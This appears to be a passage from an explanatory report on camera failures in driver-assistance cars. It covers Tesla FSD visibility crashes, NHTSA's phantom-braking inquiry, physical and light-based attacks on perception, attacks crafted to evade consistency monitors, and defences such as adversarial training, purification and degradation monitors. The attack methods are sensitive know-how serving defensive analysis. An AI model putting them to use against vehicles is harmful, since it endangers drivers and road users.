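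Even an accurate count wouldn't give a crash rate, because the crash reports under the order don't include the number of cars in use or the distance they drove. As a hypothetical example, if FSD covered 4 billion miles during the period of the nine crashes, the rate would be one such crash every 444 million miles. If only 1 percent of those miles were in poor visibility, the rate in poor visibility would be one every 4.4 million miles. If also only one crash in three became known, it would be one every 1.5 million miles.

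In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, but not for its mileage in glare, fog or dust. The monthly figures would supply part of the mileage data needed to calculate accident rates. Without mileage for those conditions, nobody can calculate how much riskier FSD becomes when camera visibility is poor, or compare FSD with human drivers in the same conditions.

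Tesla's published averages can't answer this either. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives the company's figures for major collisions, meaning those in which an airbag deployed:

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas with supervised FSD | 5.1 to 5.7 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.1 million |
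| Tesla's estimate of the US average | 699,000 |

The claim of "seven times safer" compares the first row with the last. The senators object that Tesla compared airbag deployments in its own cars with a federal category of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which includes many milder crashes. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla. Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas avoids most of these problems and reduces the advantage to a factor of about 2.4 to 2.7. Some of this remaining advantage could still reflect where and when owners use FSD, including whether they switch it off in fog.

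An average crash rate can also hide a serious weakness. If 1 percent of miles are driven in poor visibility and a crash is 20 times as likely on those miles, the overall crash rate rises by only 19 percent, but those miles account for about a sixth of all crashes. FSD could therefore be safer than manual driving overall and still be dangerous when the sun is low.

Tesla's figures give a sense of scale for the invented chain. At an average of 30 mph, one major collision in 5.4 million miles is about 56 in 10 million hours. If every crash in the chain were a major one, its rate of 2 in 10 million hours would be about 4 percent of Tesla's rate. The higher rate of 45, from the version in which low sun worsens several terms together, would be about 80 percent. The available crash records are too incomplete to tell which is closer to the truth.

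### The unexpected-braking inquiry

Perception errors other than missed objects can also be dangerous. In February 2022, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) opened an inquiry into Teslas that braked on highways for no apparent reason, which drivers called phantom braking. The inquiry began with 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars, and later grew to 695,000 cars and about 25,900 incidents.

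The agency closed the inquiry on June 29, 2026, and announced it on July 2. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) identifies no collisions among these incidents and cites a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph over 1 to 3 seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and didn't stop completely.

The absence of collisions is plausible. If a following driver copies the slowdown after a delay, the gap shrinks by the loss of speed multiplied by the delay. For a loss of 15 mph (6.7 metres a second) and a delay of 1.5 seconds, that is 10 metres. A car following 2 seconds behind at 70 mph has a gap of about 63 metres, which is more than enough. A car half a second behind has 16 metres, and a slightly slower reaction would use up the rest.

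NHTSA didn't establish a cause, but there are signs that it was at least partly perceptual. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead that would explain the braking, and many described sunny roads with shadows across them. Some of Tesla's data also showed behaviour that coincided with its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. However, complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity about recalls and the inquiry, so they are an imperfect measure of how often the cars braked unexpectedly.

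If shadows were responsible, this would be an ordinary perception error, like the fence that confuses stereo software, not camera noise. The inquiry is therefore good evidence that software can misread a road in ways that affect a car's speed, but only weak evidence that sensor noise or degradation causes such errors.

The braking problem and the visibility crashes may also be connected through how much evidence of an obstacle the system needs before it reacts. Requiring stronger evidence reduces braking for shadows but causes the system to miss more real vehicles. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla what it changed after April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. Tesla's answer was among those postponed to September.

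NHTSA states that closing the inquiry doesn't mean there is no safety defect. Two months later, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported on two fatal US crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla had redacted the reasons. The crashes show how dangerous an unnecessary stop can be, but nothing public connects either one to a camera. They may also involve a different problem from the braking inquiry, in which the cars had only slowed down.

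### Whether anyone attacks cameras on the road

Investigators have not publicly traced any road crash to a deliberate attack on a car's camera. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, because a patch on a sign would affect every vulnerable car that passed, and someone would eventually notice repeated errors at one place.

This evidence would be stronger if investigators routinely looked for attacks. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility includes light sources that stop the system from classifying objects properly, whether the source is the sun or a lamp that someone aimed at the car. None of the 24 requests covers deliberate interference with the cameras. A brief pulse of light leaves no trace at the roadside, and in the recording it may look like glare or a fault. A crash caused by an isolated attack could therefore easily be counted as an ordinary visibility crash.

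The better reason to expect few camera attacks is that easier kinds of sabotage exist, such as knocking over a stop sign, as Gilmer and colleagues argue. An attacker who can choose will normally use the easiest method that works. Crude methods also tend to work on every make of car and on human drivers. On this view, camera attacks add risk only when they offer attackers something that cruder methods don't.

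Real interference with robotaxis fits the objection. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cones were cheap, and the method required no technical skill and worked on cars with lidar and radar as well as cameras.

A camera attack can give the attacker deniability. A missing sign is obvious to the next person who passes, but light that looks like glare may leave the manufacturer, the driver and the weather as the only apparent causes of a crash. Deniability would matter more to a government or a criminal group than to a vandal. Attackers who want it would favour light or sound, because a patch, a film or a scratched lens stays behind as evidence.

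Patches could also attract attackers because a pattern that fools one car will probably fool others of the same model, which run the same software. But a patch reaches only the traffic on one road, and in the 2024 tests on production cars, even the successful patterns worked on just one car. To reach a whole fleet, an attacker would do better to tamper with its software or training data, as with the malicious image processors that hid people from the car. That takes far more access, but a single success could affect thousands of cars, and the cost of each attempt on the road would no longer matter. Regulation 155 addresses part of this threat by requiring manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers.

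Someone who wants to harm a particular passenger might accept a high cost, and might value an attack that spares other cars, such as the patch that does nothing until a laser activates it. Reliability is then the main problem. With the chain's 0.02 chance of a crash per attempt, the chance of at least one crash in *n* independent attempts is

$$P = 1 - 0.98^{\,n}$$

An attacker would need 35 attempts for an even chance of success, and each failure gives the target or the manufacturer another opportunity to notice. Repeated unexplained glare on the same car also makes the attack harder to deny. If practising on the same model beforehand raised the chance to 0.18 per attempt, four attempts would be enough, making a targeted attack much more plausible.

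Making cars stop is easier than making them crash. The attacker doesn't need perception to miss an obstacle or the driver to fail to react, so the last two terms of the chain no longer lower the chance of success. A traffic cone is enough to keep a stationary car from moving, but light can stop a moving car from a distance. On a fast road, the danger is then that traffic behind will hit the car.

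## Detecting a bad image and driving safely despite it

Engineers can protect a car against bad camera images by training the network to give the right answer anyway, building a monitor that detects unreliable images, and planning what the car does after an alarm. Each of these measures can fail while the others work. In some of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, for example, the car warned the driver only immediately before impact.

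### Keeping the network right on a bad image

The best-known method is adversarial training, which attacks the network while it learns. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) is the usual source for its objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *f<sub>θ</sub>* is the network with weights *θ*, *x* an image, *y* the correct answer and *L* the loss. The inner maximisation searches for the change *δ*, no larger than *ε*, that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that altered image. If each search takes ten steps, training needs about eleven times as much computation as usual.

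The finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one, but it usually makes more errors on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) measures this loss of accuracy on a large collection of everyday photographs. Robust classifiers got 50 to 84 percent of the clean images right, compared with 93.58 percent for the best reference model. When an attacker could change each value by up to 4 levels, the robust classifiers got 26 to 64 percent right.

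Driving detectors show a similar loss. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) rebuilt a standard detector using RobustDet, a published method related to adversarial training. Average precision under a strong attack rose from 0.18 to 6.2, but on clean street images it fell from 30.2 to 19.8 overall and from 12.4 to 8.1 for small objects, which include distant pedestrians. The researchers note that better training settings might reduce the loss.

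Newer methods offer a better trade-off between accuracy under attack and accuracy on clean images. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) concerns networks that work out where a picture was taken. Its method raised one network's accuracy under attack from zero to 47.3 percent and lowered its accuracy on clean images by 4.6 points. Plain adversarial training did better under attack but lowered accuracy on clean images by 14.3 points.

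Training on corrupted images prepares the network for random fog, blur or noise on average, rather than for the worst case. It takes less computation because it doesn't have to search for the worst case, and it helped the Volkswagen test car drive with real mud and low sun. But it only prepares the network for conditions similar to those in the training set. Adversarial training has the same limitation. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on driving detectors, reports that adversarial training failed against unfamiliar attacks.

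### A comparison on driving software

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several defences on both finding stop signs with YOLOv8 and estimating the distance to the car ahead with Supercombo, the network in the driver-assistance software openpilot. For the distance task, they altered the pixels around that car in recorded video.

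Random noise shifted the distance estimate by 0.3 metres on average when the car was within 20 metres. Auto-PGD, an iterative attack that adjusts its step size, shifted it by 34.45 metres, so a car 15 metres ahead would appear about 49 metres away. The table gives the average error under Auto-PGD with each defence. A positive error means the car appears too far away.

| Defence | Within 20 m | At 60–80 m | Added time per image |
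|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | None |
| Median blurring | 25.6 m | 2.2 m | About 20 ms |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.9 m | 0.9 m | About 20 ms |
| Random resizing and padding | 5.0 m | −21.3 m | About 20 ms |
| Training on noisy images | 7.4 m | 7.0 m | None |
| Training on four mixed attacks | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | None |
| Diffusion purification | 5.0 m | −3.8 m | 1–2 s |

Random resizing appears to work well at close range, but the resizing itself distorts distance estimates. On images with only random noise, it produced average errors of 4.5 metres up close and −24.2 metres far away. These averages can also hide errors, because an estimate 10 metres too long cancels one 10 metres too short.

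Training on mixed attacks did best among the methods that add no delay. Chen, Wang and colleagues warn that this training harms long-range estimates, citing an average error of −43.04 metres at 60 to 80 metres. An error that large would place a car 70 metres ahead at 27 metres and could trigger hard braking. However, it occurred with random noise, and the same network's error at that range was under 1.5 metres for each of the three stronger attacks. This isolated result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

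In the stop-sign tests, training YOLOv8 on RP₂, the sticker attack, made it more vulnerable to the one-step gradient attack. Its score on images altered by the gradient attack fell from 72.7 percent to 40.8 percent. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent different versions of the same picture similarly, brought only modest gains.

Chen, Wang and colleagues apparently tested the retrained networks on images altered to fool the original networks. An attacker who designed new changes for the retrained networks would probably do more damage.

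### Purification and certified bounds

Purification tries to restore the image before the network processes it. The version in the comparison uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. The model repeatedly removes some noise, then adjusts the result towards the original camera image to keep it from becoming a different scene. This method brought stop-sign detection above 93 percent under every attack tested.

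Purification takes one or two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres. It can also damage an image that needed no repair. With only random noise present, purification changed the average distance error at 60 to 80 metres from 0.1 to −5.3 metres.

Processing speed also limits defences that combine several networks. *AdROD* describes an ensemble defence that needs about 13 times the computation of the plain detector and processes 5.4 frames a second on a computer designed for vehicles and robots. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 2.6 metres between frames.

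All these defences rest on tests, and a cleverer attack might still succeed. A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most frequent label. If that label has probability *p* under noise of strength *σ*, no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

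can alter it, where length is the square root of the summed squared changes. This is the flat-boundary formula from earlier, used as a guarantee. With *σ* at a quarter of the brightness range and *p* at 97.7 percent, *R* is 0.5.

That covers very little. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a length of 0.5 allows every colour value to change by a third of a brightness level. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and shifts each colour value by 100 levels has a length of 13.6, about 27 times the bound. The network also has to work with 64 levels of added noise, four times as much as in the night example, and process many copies of each frame. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) similarly left certified methods out of their tests in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, because these methods dealt with small digital changes and extending them to physical objects was an open research problem.

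A certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same. If the network mistakes a clean picture of a pedestrian for a post, the certificate guarantees that the label will remain "post".

### Noticing that the image is bad

The simplest monitors measure statistics of the image, such as its sharpness or brightness. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) uses fixed rules to detect two faults in surveillance cameras: a covered lens that removes texture from the image, and a sudden change in brightness. On one dataset, the monitor detected 66.7 percent of the faults it was designed for and 1.6 percent of the others.

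A whole-image score can miss a small but dangerous patch of dirt. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) therefore compares two ways of locating dirt, labelling each tile of the image and labelling each pixel. Training such a system is hard partly because people disagree about how badly the same smear blocks the view.

Another method uses the perception network's uncertainty. If its confidence scores fall across the whole scene, the image may be degraded. But a network can give wrong outputs high confidence scores when an image is unlike its training data, and an empty road has no objects to score. A separate monitor can measure how much an image differs from a set of clean images, although it may also flag a clean image of an unusual street.

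Agreement checks compare two results that should match. Overlapping cameras should show the same pedestrian, and objects shouldn't jump between frames. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit compare two networks that process the same image, one that draws boxes and one that outlines objects. If they find *N*<sub>1</sub> and *N*<sub>2</sub> objects and *M* of these match in position and label, the consistency score is

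$$C = \frac{2M}{N_1 + N_2}$$

With 10 boxes, 8 outlines and 7 matches, the score is 0.78. On street images, the score averaged 0.91 without an attack and 0.1 or less when an attack targeted one of the networks. The method needs no examples of attacks for training. But if mud hides a pedestrian from both networks, the score doesn't drop, because their outputs still match.

### A camera monitor from May 2026

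Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, describes a monitor that tries to warn before perception fails. From a single image, a small network estimates which of 12 degradations are present, how severe each is from 0 to 1, and which parts of the picture are unreliable. It combines the severities *sᵢ* into a health index:

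$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{12} (1 - s_i)^{k_i}$$

The exponent *kᵢ* is larger for degradations that Aher considers more dangerous. Because the formula multiplies, one severe fault can lower the index sharply even if everything else is fine. An occluded lens at severity 0.5 gives an index of 0.28, whereas an average over all 12 degradations would barely change. Aher calls an index of at least 0.9 healthy, one below 0.6 critical, and anything in between degraded.

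The training images came from KITTI, a standard set of street recordings. Software added one or two degradations at known strengths, so nobody had to label the damage by hand. The software used estimated distances to make fog thicker farther away. On test images made the same way, the estimated index was off by 0.064 on average.

Aher then increased each degradation in steps of 0.1 and compared the point where the index fell below 0.8 with the point where a YOLOv8 detector's average precision had dropped by 20 percent. The "lead time" in the table is the gap between these two points.

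| Degradation | Exponent | Lead time (severity) | Correlation with detector precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Rain | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Snow | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Low light | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Motion blur | 1.54 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Compression | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Lens occlusion | 1.84 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Defocus | 1.54 | Detector didn't fail | −0.91 |
| Glare | 1.65 | Detector didn't fail | 0.89 |
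| Dark corners | 0.77 | Detector didn't fail | 0.75 |
| Sensor noise | 1.05 | Detector didn't fail | 0.73 |
| Wrong exposure | 0.95 | Detector didn't fail | 0.90 |

The average lead for the seven degradations that made the detector fail was 0.47, measured as a difference in severity, not in time. A lead of 0.50 gives five minutes' warning if fog thickens steadily from nothing to full strength over ten minutes, but no warning if a lorry throws mud over the lens between two frames.

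Much of the lead also follows from the warning threshold of 0.8. By the formula, fog takes the index below that threshold at a severity of 0.16, so an accurate monitor will warn long before a detector that tolerates moderate fog fails. The monitor also warned about all five degradations that never made the detector fail. Its lead of 0.90 for compression means it warned at a severity of 0.1 or less, where the correct index is at least 0.92 and so still above the threshold. These warnings may be sensible caution, but many would seem like false alarms to a driver.

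The comparison with other methods is more convincing. Three standard measures of image quality and the detector's own confidence gave no advance warning, while a method that measured how far an image differed from clean ones gave a lead of 0.19.

Without further training, the monitor recognised the weather in real photographs of fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2 percent. Those photographs all show bad weather, and Aher doesn't report a false-alarm rate for clean images. Aher also lists faults the monitor doesn't cover, including wipers across the lens, dead pixels, misaligned lenses and long-term ageing.

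The monitor takes 2.3 milliseconds per image on a powerful graphics card, but the images are only 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, the pedestrian 35 metres ahead is about 21 pixels tall and 3 or 4 wide, so a smear that small could hide them. The map of unreliable areas helps the car decide which detected objects to trust, but if the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box to check against the map.

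### One false alarm every nine hours

Even a monitor that wrongly rejects only one good frame in a million raises a false alarm about every 9.3 hours on a camera running at 30 frames a second. A car with eight such cameras would have one about every 70 minutes. A million cars with one camera each, driven 300 hours a year, would have more than 30 million false alarms a year.

Real attacks are so rare that almost every attack alarm would be false. Even if someone attacked each car once every 10,000 hours of driving, there would be about 1,100 false alarms for every attack. Drivers learn to ignore alarms that are mostly false.

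Published scores can make a detector look more usable than it is. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit report an area under the curve (AUC) of 99.9 percent for their best pairs of networks. This is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. If the scores for clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that allows one false alarm in 1,000 clean frames catches 90 percent of attacked frames, but one that allows one in a million catches only 35 percent.

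Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms, and waiting for three takes only a tenth of a second. If each good frame independently had a 1 percent chance of an alarm, three in a row would occur by chance once in a million. The actual rate should be higher because consecutive frames are far from independent. A shadow that triggers one alarm will probably still be there in the next frame.

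Very low false-alarm rates also take a long time to verify. Ma, Yan and Wu had no false alarms in 9.09 hours of video, but the true rate could still be as high as one every three hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor raises at most one false alarm per 1,000 hours, it would have to run for about 3,000 hours without any.

How many false alarms a car can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. One every nine hours is harmless if the car only runs the washer, but dangerous if it stops on a motorway. A sensible design therefore uses a low threshold for mild responses and requires much stronger evidence before the car stops.

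### Why an attacker is a harder test than fog

Fog affects the image in the same way whether or not the car has a monitor. If the monitor misses 1 percent of foggy frames at random, it will catch the fog a moment later. An attacker who knows the monitor can search for exactly the images it misses:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta) \ge \tau$$

Here *m* is the monitor's score for the image, and the monitor raises an alarm when *m* is below *τ*. A high detection rate in fog is therefore little evidence that the monitor will detect an attack, because the attacker can always use the rare bad images that the monitor misses.

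Chen, Monteuuis and Petit tried this on their own detector by rewarding the attack for making the two networks agree. The consistency score rose to 0.52, while the box detector's average precision still fell from 29.8 to 1.2. Their detector's AUC dropped to 0.95, which they consider effective. Under the same bell-curve assumption, though, a threshold that allows one false alarm in 1,000 frames would catch only 22 percent of these images, and a threshold that allows one in a million would catch less than 1 percent.

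Comparing frames does not help if the error persists across them. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports that patches misled driving models for 6 to 8 frames in a row on average, long enough to defeat a check that requires agreement over 3 to 5 frames. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern on a vehicle that shifts its perceived position smoothly as the viewing angle changes. This shift resembles ordinary movement to the tracker and can make the car behind brake hard or give up overtaking. *FlyTrap* (2025), which studies drones that follow a person, reports a printed umbrella designed to pass checks for consistency across both frames and models.

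Sahu and colleagues' detector recognised all three attacks it had learned, but they assumed the attacker didn't know about it. They argue that evading the detector with sound or electromagnetic signals would be hard because it would require very precise patterns, which background interference would disturb. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

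Slowing down is often the best first response, because it makes the same perception error less dangerous. If a car can rely on detecting an obstacle only within a distance *d*, its highest safe speed is

$$v = \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad} - at$$

where *a* is its deceleration and *t* the delay before it brakes. Suppose fog cuts *d* to 20 metres and the delay is 0.3 seconds. The limit is 53 km/h on a dry road and 41 km/h on a slippery one. If the detector may also lose the obstacle for a second, the limits fall to 36 and 31 km/h. Those speeds are reasonable in a town but dangerous on a motorway where other traffic doesn't slow down.

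Aher proposes that, as the damage worsens, the car should first leave a larger gap to the car ahead, then request that the driver take over, and finally perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise recommends slowing down, leaving more space or reducing automation when confidence in the sensors is low.

When a Level 3 lane-keeping system asks the driver to take over, UN Regulation 157 normally gives them at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. At 110 km/h, the car travels 306 metres in 10 seconds, still relying on the sensors that prompted the request. A handover works for gathering fog, which the car can detect early, but not for a sudden splash of mud. At Level 2 the driver should already be watching the road, and a robotaxi without a steering wheel has no driver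 to take over.

The last resort is the minimal risk condition. Braking gently at 3 metres per second squared, a car needs 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 156 metres from 110 km/h. If the road was clear for that distance just before the camera failed, the car can stop in its lane using data from before the failure, unless something moves into its path. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a live lane, but it requires working sensors to the side and behind. Sahu and colleagues suggest a backup controller with safe actions calculated in advance, such as parking.

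Cleaning the lens is the only one of these responses that can restore the image. It works on dust, mud, salt and water, but not on scratches, defocus, fog in the air or a low sun. If the picture is no better after a wash, the car should stop treating the problem as dirt and reduce its speed or call for maintenance. The spray blurs the view while the washer runs, so the car should avoid cleaning all its forward cameras at once.

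### The camera-only dispute

When the image is bad, radar and lidar can take over some of the camera's work. Tesla and companies such as Waymo have long disagreed about whether these sensors make a car safer.

Elon Musk argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar reduce safety because the car has to choose which sensor to rely on when they disagree. Such disagreements are a real problem. Suppose the camera misses 1 percent of obstacles and the radar 5 percent, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.05 percent, but it also brakes for the false obstacles of both. If it brakes only when both report one, it almost never brakes for a false obstacle, but it misses about 6 percent of real ones. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* adds that attackers can exploit the rules for settling disagreements.

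The case for more sensors is that they fail in different conditions. Darkness and glare that ruin a camera image don't affect radar, and lidar supplies its own light. When sensors disagree, the car can also use the cause to decide which to rely on, for example by giving radar more weight when the camera faces a low sun. *Talk2Sensors* (2026) describes one existing method that shifts weight away from a sensor as its hardware degrades. Removing the second sensor avoids disagreements, but the camera's errors remain and the car has no other sensor to check them against.

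The benefit depends on the sensors failing independently, though. If a shared cause makes both sensors miss the same 0.1 percent of obstacles, the combined miss rate in the example rises from 0.05 to 0.15 percent. Improving the radar cannot bring that rate below 0.1 percent.

Cao and colleagues looked for such a shared cause in 2021 and found one in the obstacle's shape. Stickers change an object's camera image but hardly affect lidar, whereas a change of shape alters both the image and the pattern of laser reflections. With full knowledge of the software, they calculated slightly deformed objects that both the camera and lidar networks would miss, including a traffic cone that looked worn or broken.

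In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the deformed cone in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none. Neither the camera nor the lidar network detected the deformed cone in any frame, so the software had no disagreement between them to resolve. The researchers also printed a 75-centimetre cube and drove past it with a real lidar, which detected it in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box. In a miniature street, a real camera and lidar both missed a small printed cone at 18 of 20 positions.

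The best defence the researchers tried, a smoothing filter, still let 66 percent of attacks succeed. They never tested the complete attack on a full-size car, and they studied only software that combines the two sensors by fixed rules. They suggest that radar might make the attack harder, but they couldn't rule out that the attack would still succeed, since an object's shape also affects radar.

This shows that attackers can fool two sensors at once, but not that the sensors often fail together by accident. Producing the cone took a long search, and *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, still calls finding one method that works on both sensors a significant challenge. The camera image also wasn't noisy or damaged. Mud or glare on a camera would not have affected the lidar's view of an ordinary cone.

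*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes another attack, which places false lidar returns so that they are consistent with the camera image. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* examines attacks that make genuine data from the two sensors arrive out of step. If the lidar data lag the camera data by 0.2 seconds and an oncoming car has a closing speed of 100 km/h, the sensors' positions for the car differ by 5.6 metres. A detector trained to recognise such mismatches had fundamental limitations and may not work in unfamiliar traffic or against an attacker who adapts.

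More recent tests suggest that the way software combines data from the sensors can remove the benefit of their independence. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, blurred the front camera's images in a set of recorded drives and left the radar data untouched. They tested two networks that detect objects and three that estimate distance.

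| Network | Task and score | No attack | Strong vertical blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection, average precision | 0.363 | 0.272 |
| CRN | Detection, average precision | 0.473 | 0.354 |
| DORN | Distance, average error | 2.4 m | 10.3 m |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance, average error | 2.0 m | 10.4 m |

Working radar didn't prevent these losses. Removing 70 percent of the radar points lowered the two detectors' precision by only about 3 percent. Zhou and colleagues explain that such detectors typically propose objects from the camera image and then use radar to refine them. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the software discards the radar echo that could have revealed them.

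The 25 percent fall in detection may understate the problem. RADIANT's precision levelled off at about 0.27 under seven of the eight camera attacks. The recordings come from cars with six cameras, and the researchers altered only the front camera's images. If the scores include the other five cameras, the blur may have removed nearly everything the front camera contributed.

The simulated cars that Sahu and colleagues attacked also drove badly when their camera images were blurred, even though their other sensors still worked. A second sensor is therefore most useful if it can make the car brake without confirmation from the camera. Allowing this brings back the problem of false obstacles, but detecting camera degradation reliably can reduce it. The car can normally require the sensors to agree, and let radar or lidar act alone once it detects that the camera is impaired.

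A camera-only car has some redundancy too, because its cameras' fields of view overlap. This helps when mud covers one lens, but much less in fog, darkness or a low sun ahead, which can affect every forward camera at once. The car then has no other kind of sensor to fall back on, so it has to recognise the problem early enough to slow down, hand over control or stop.
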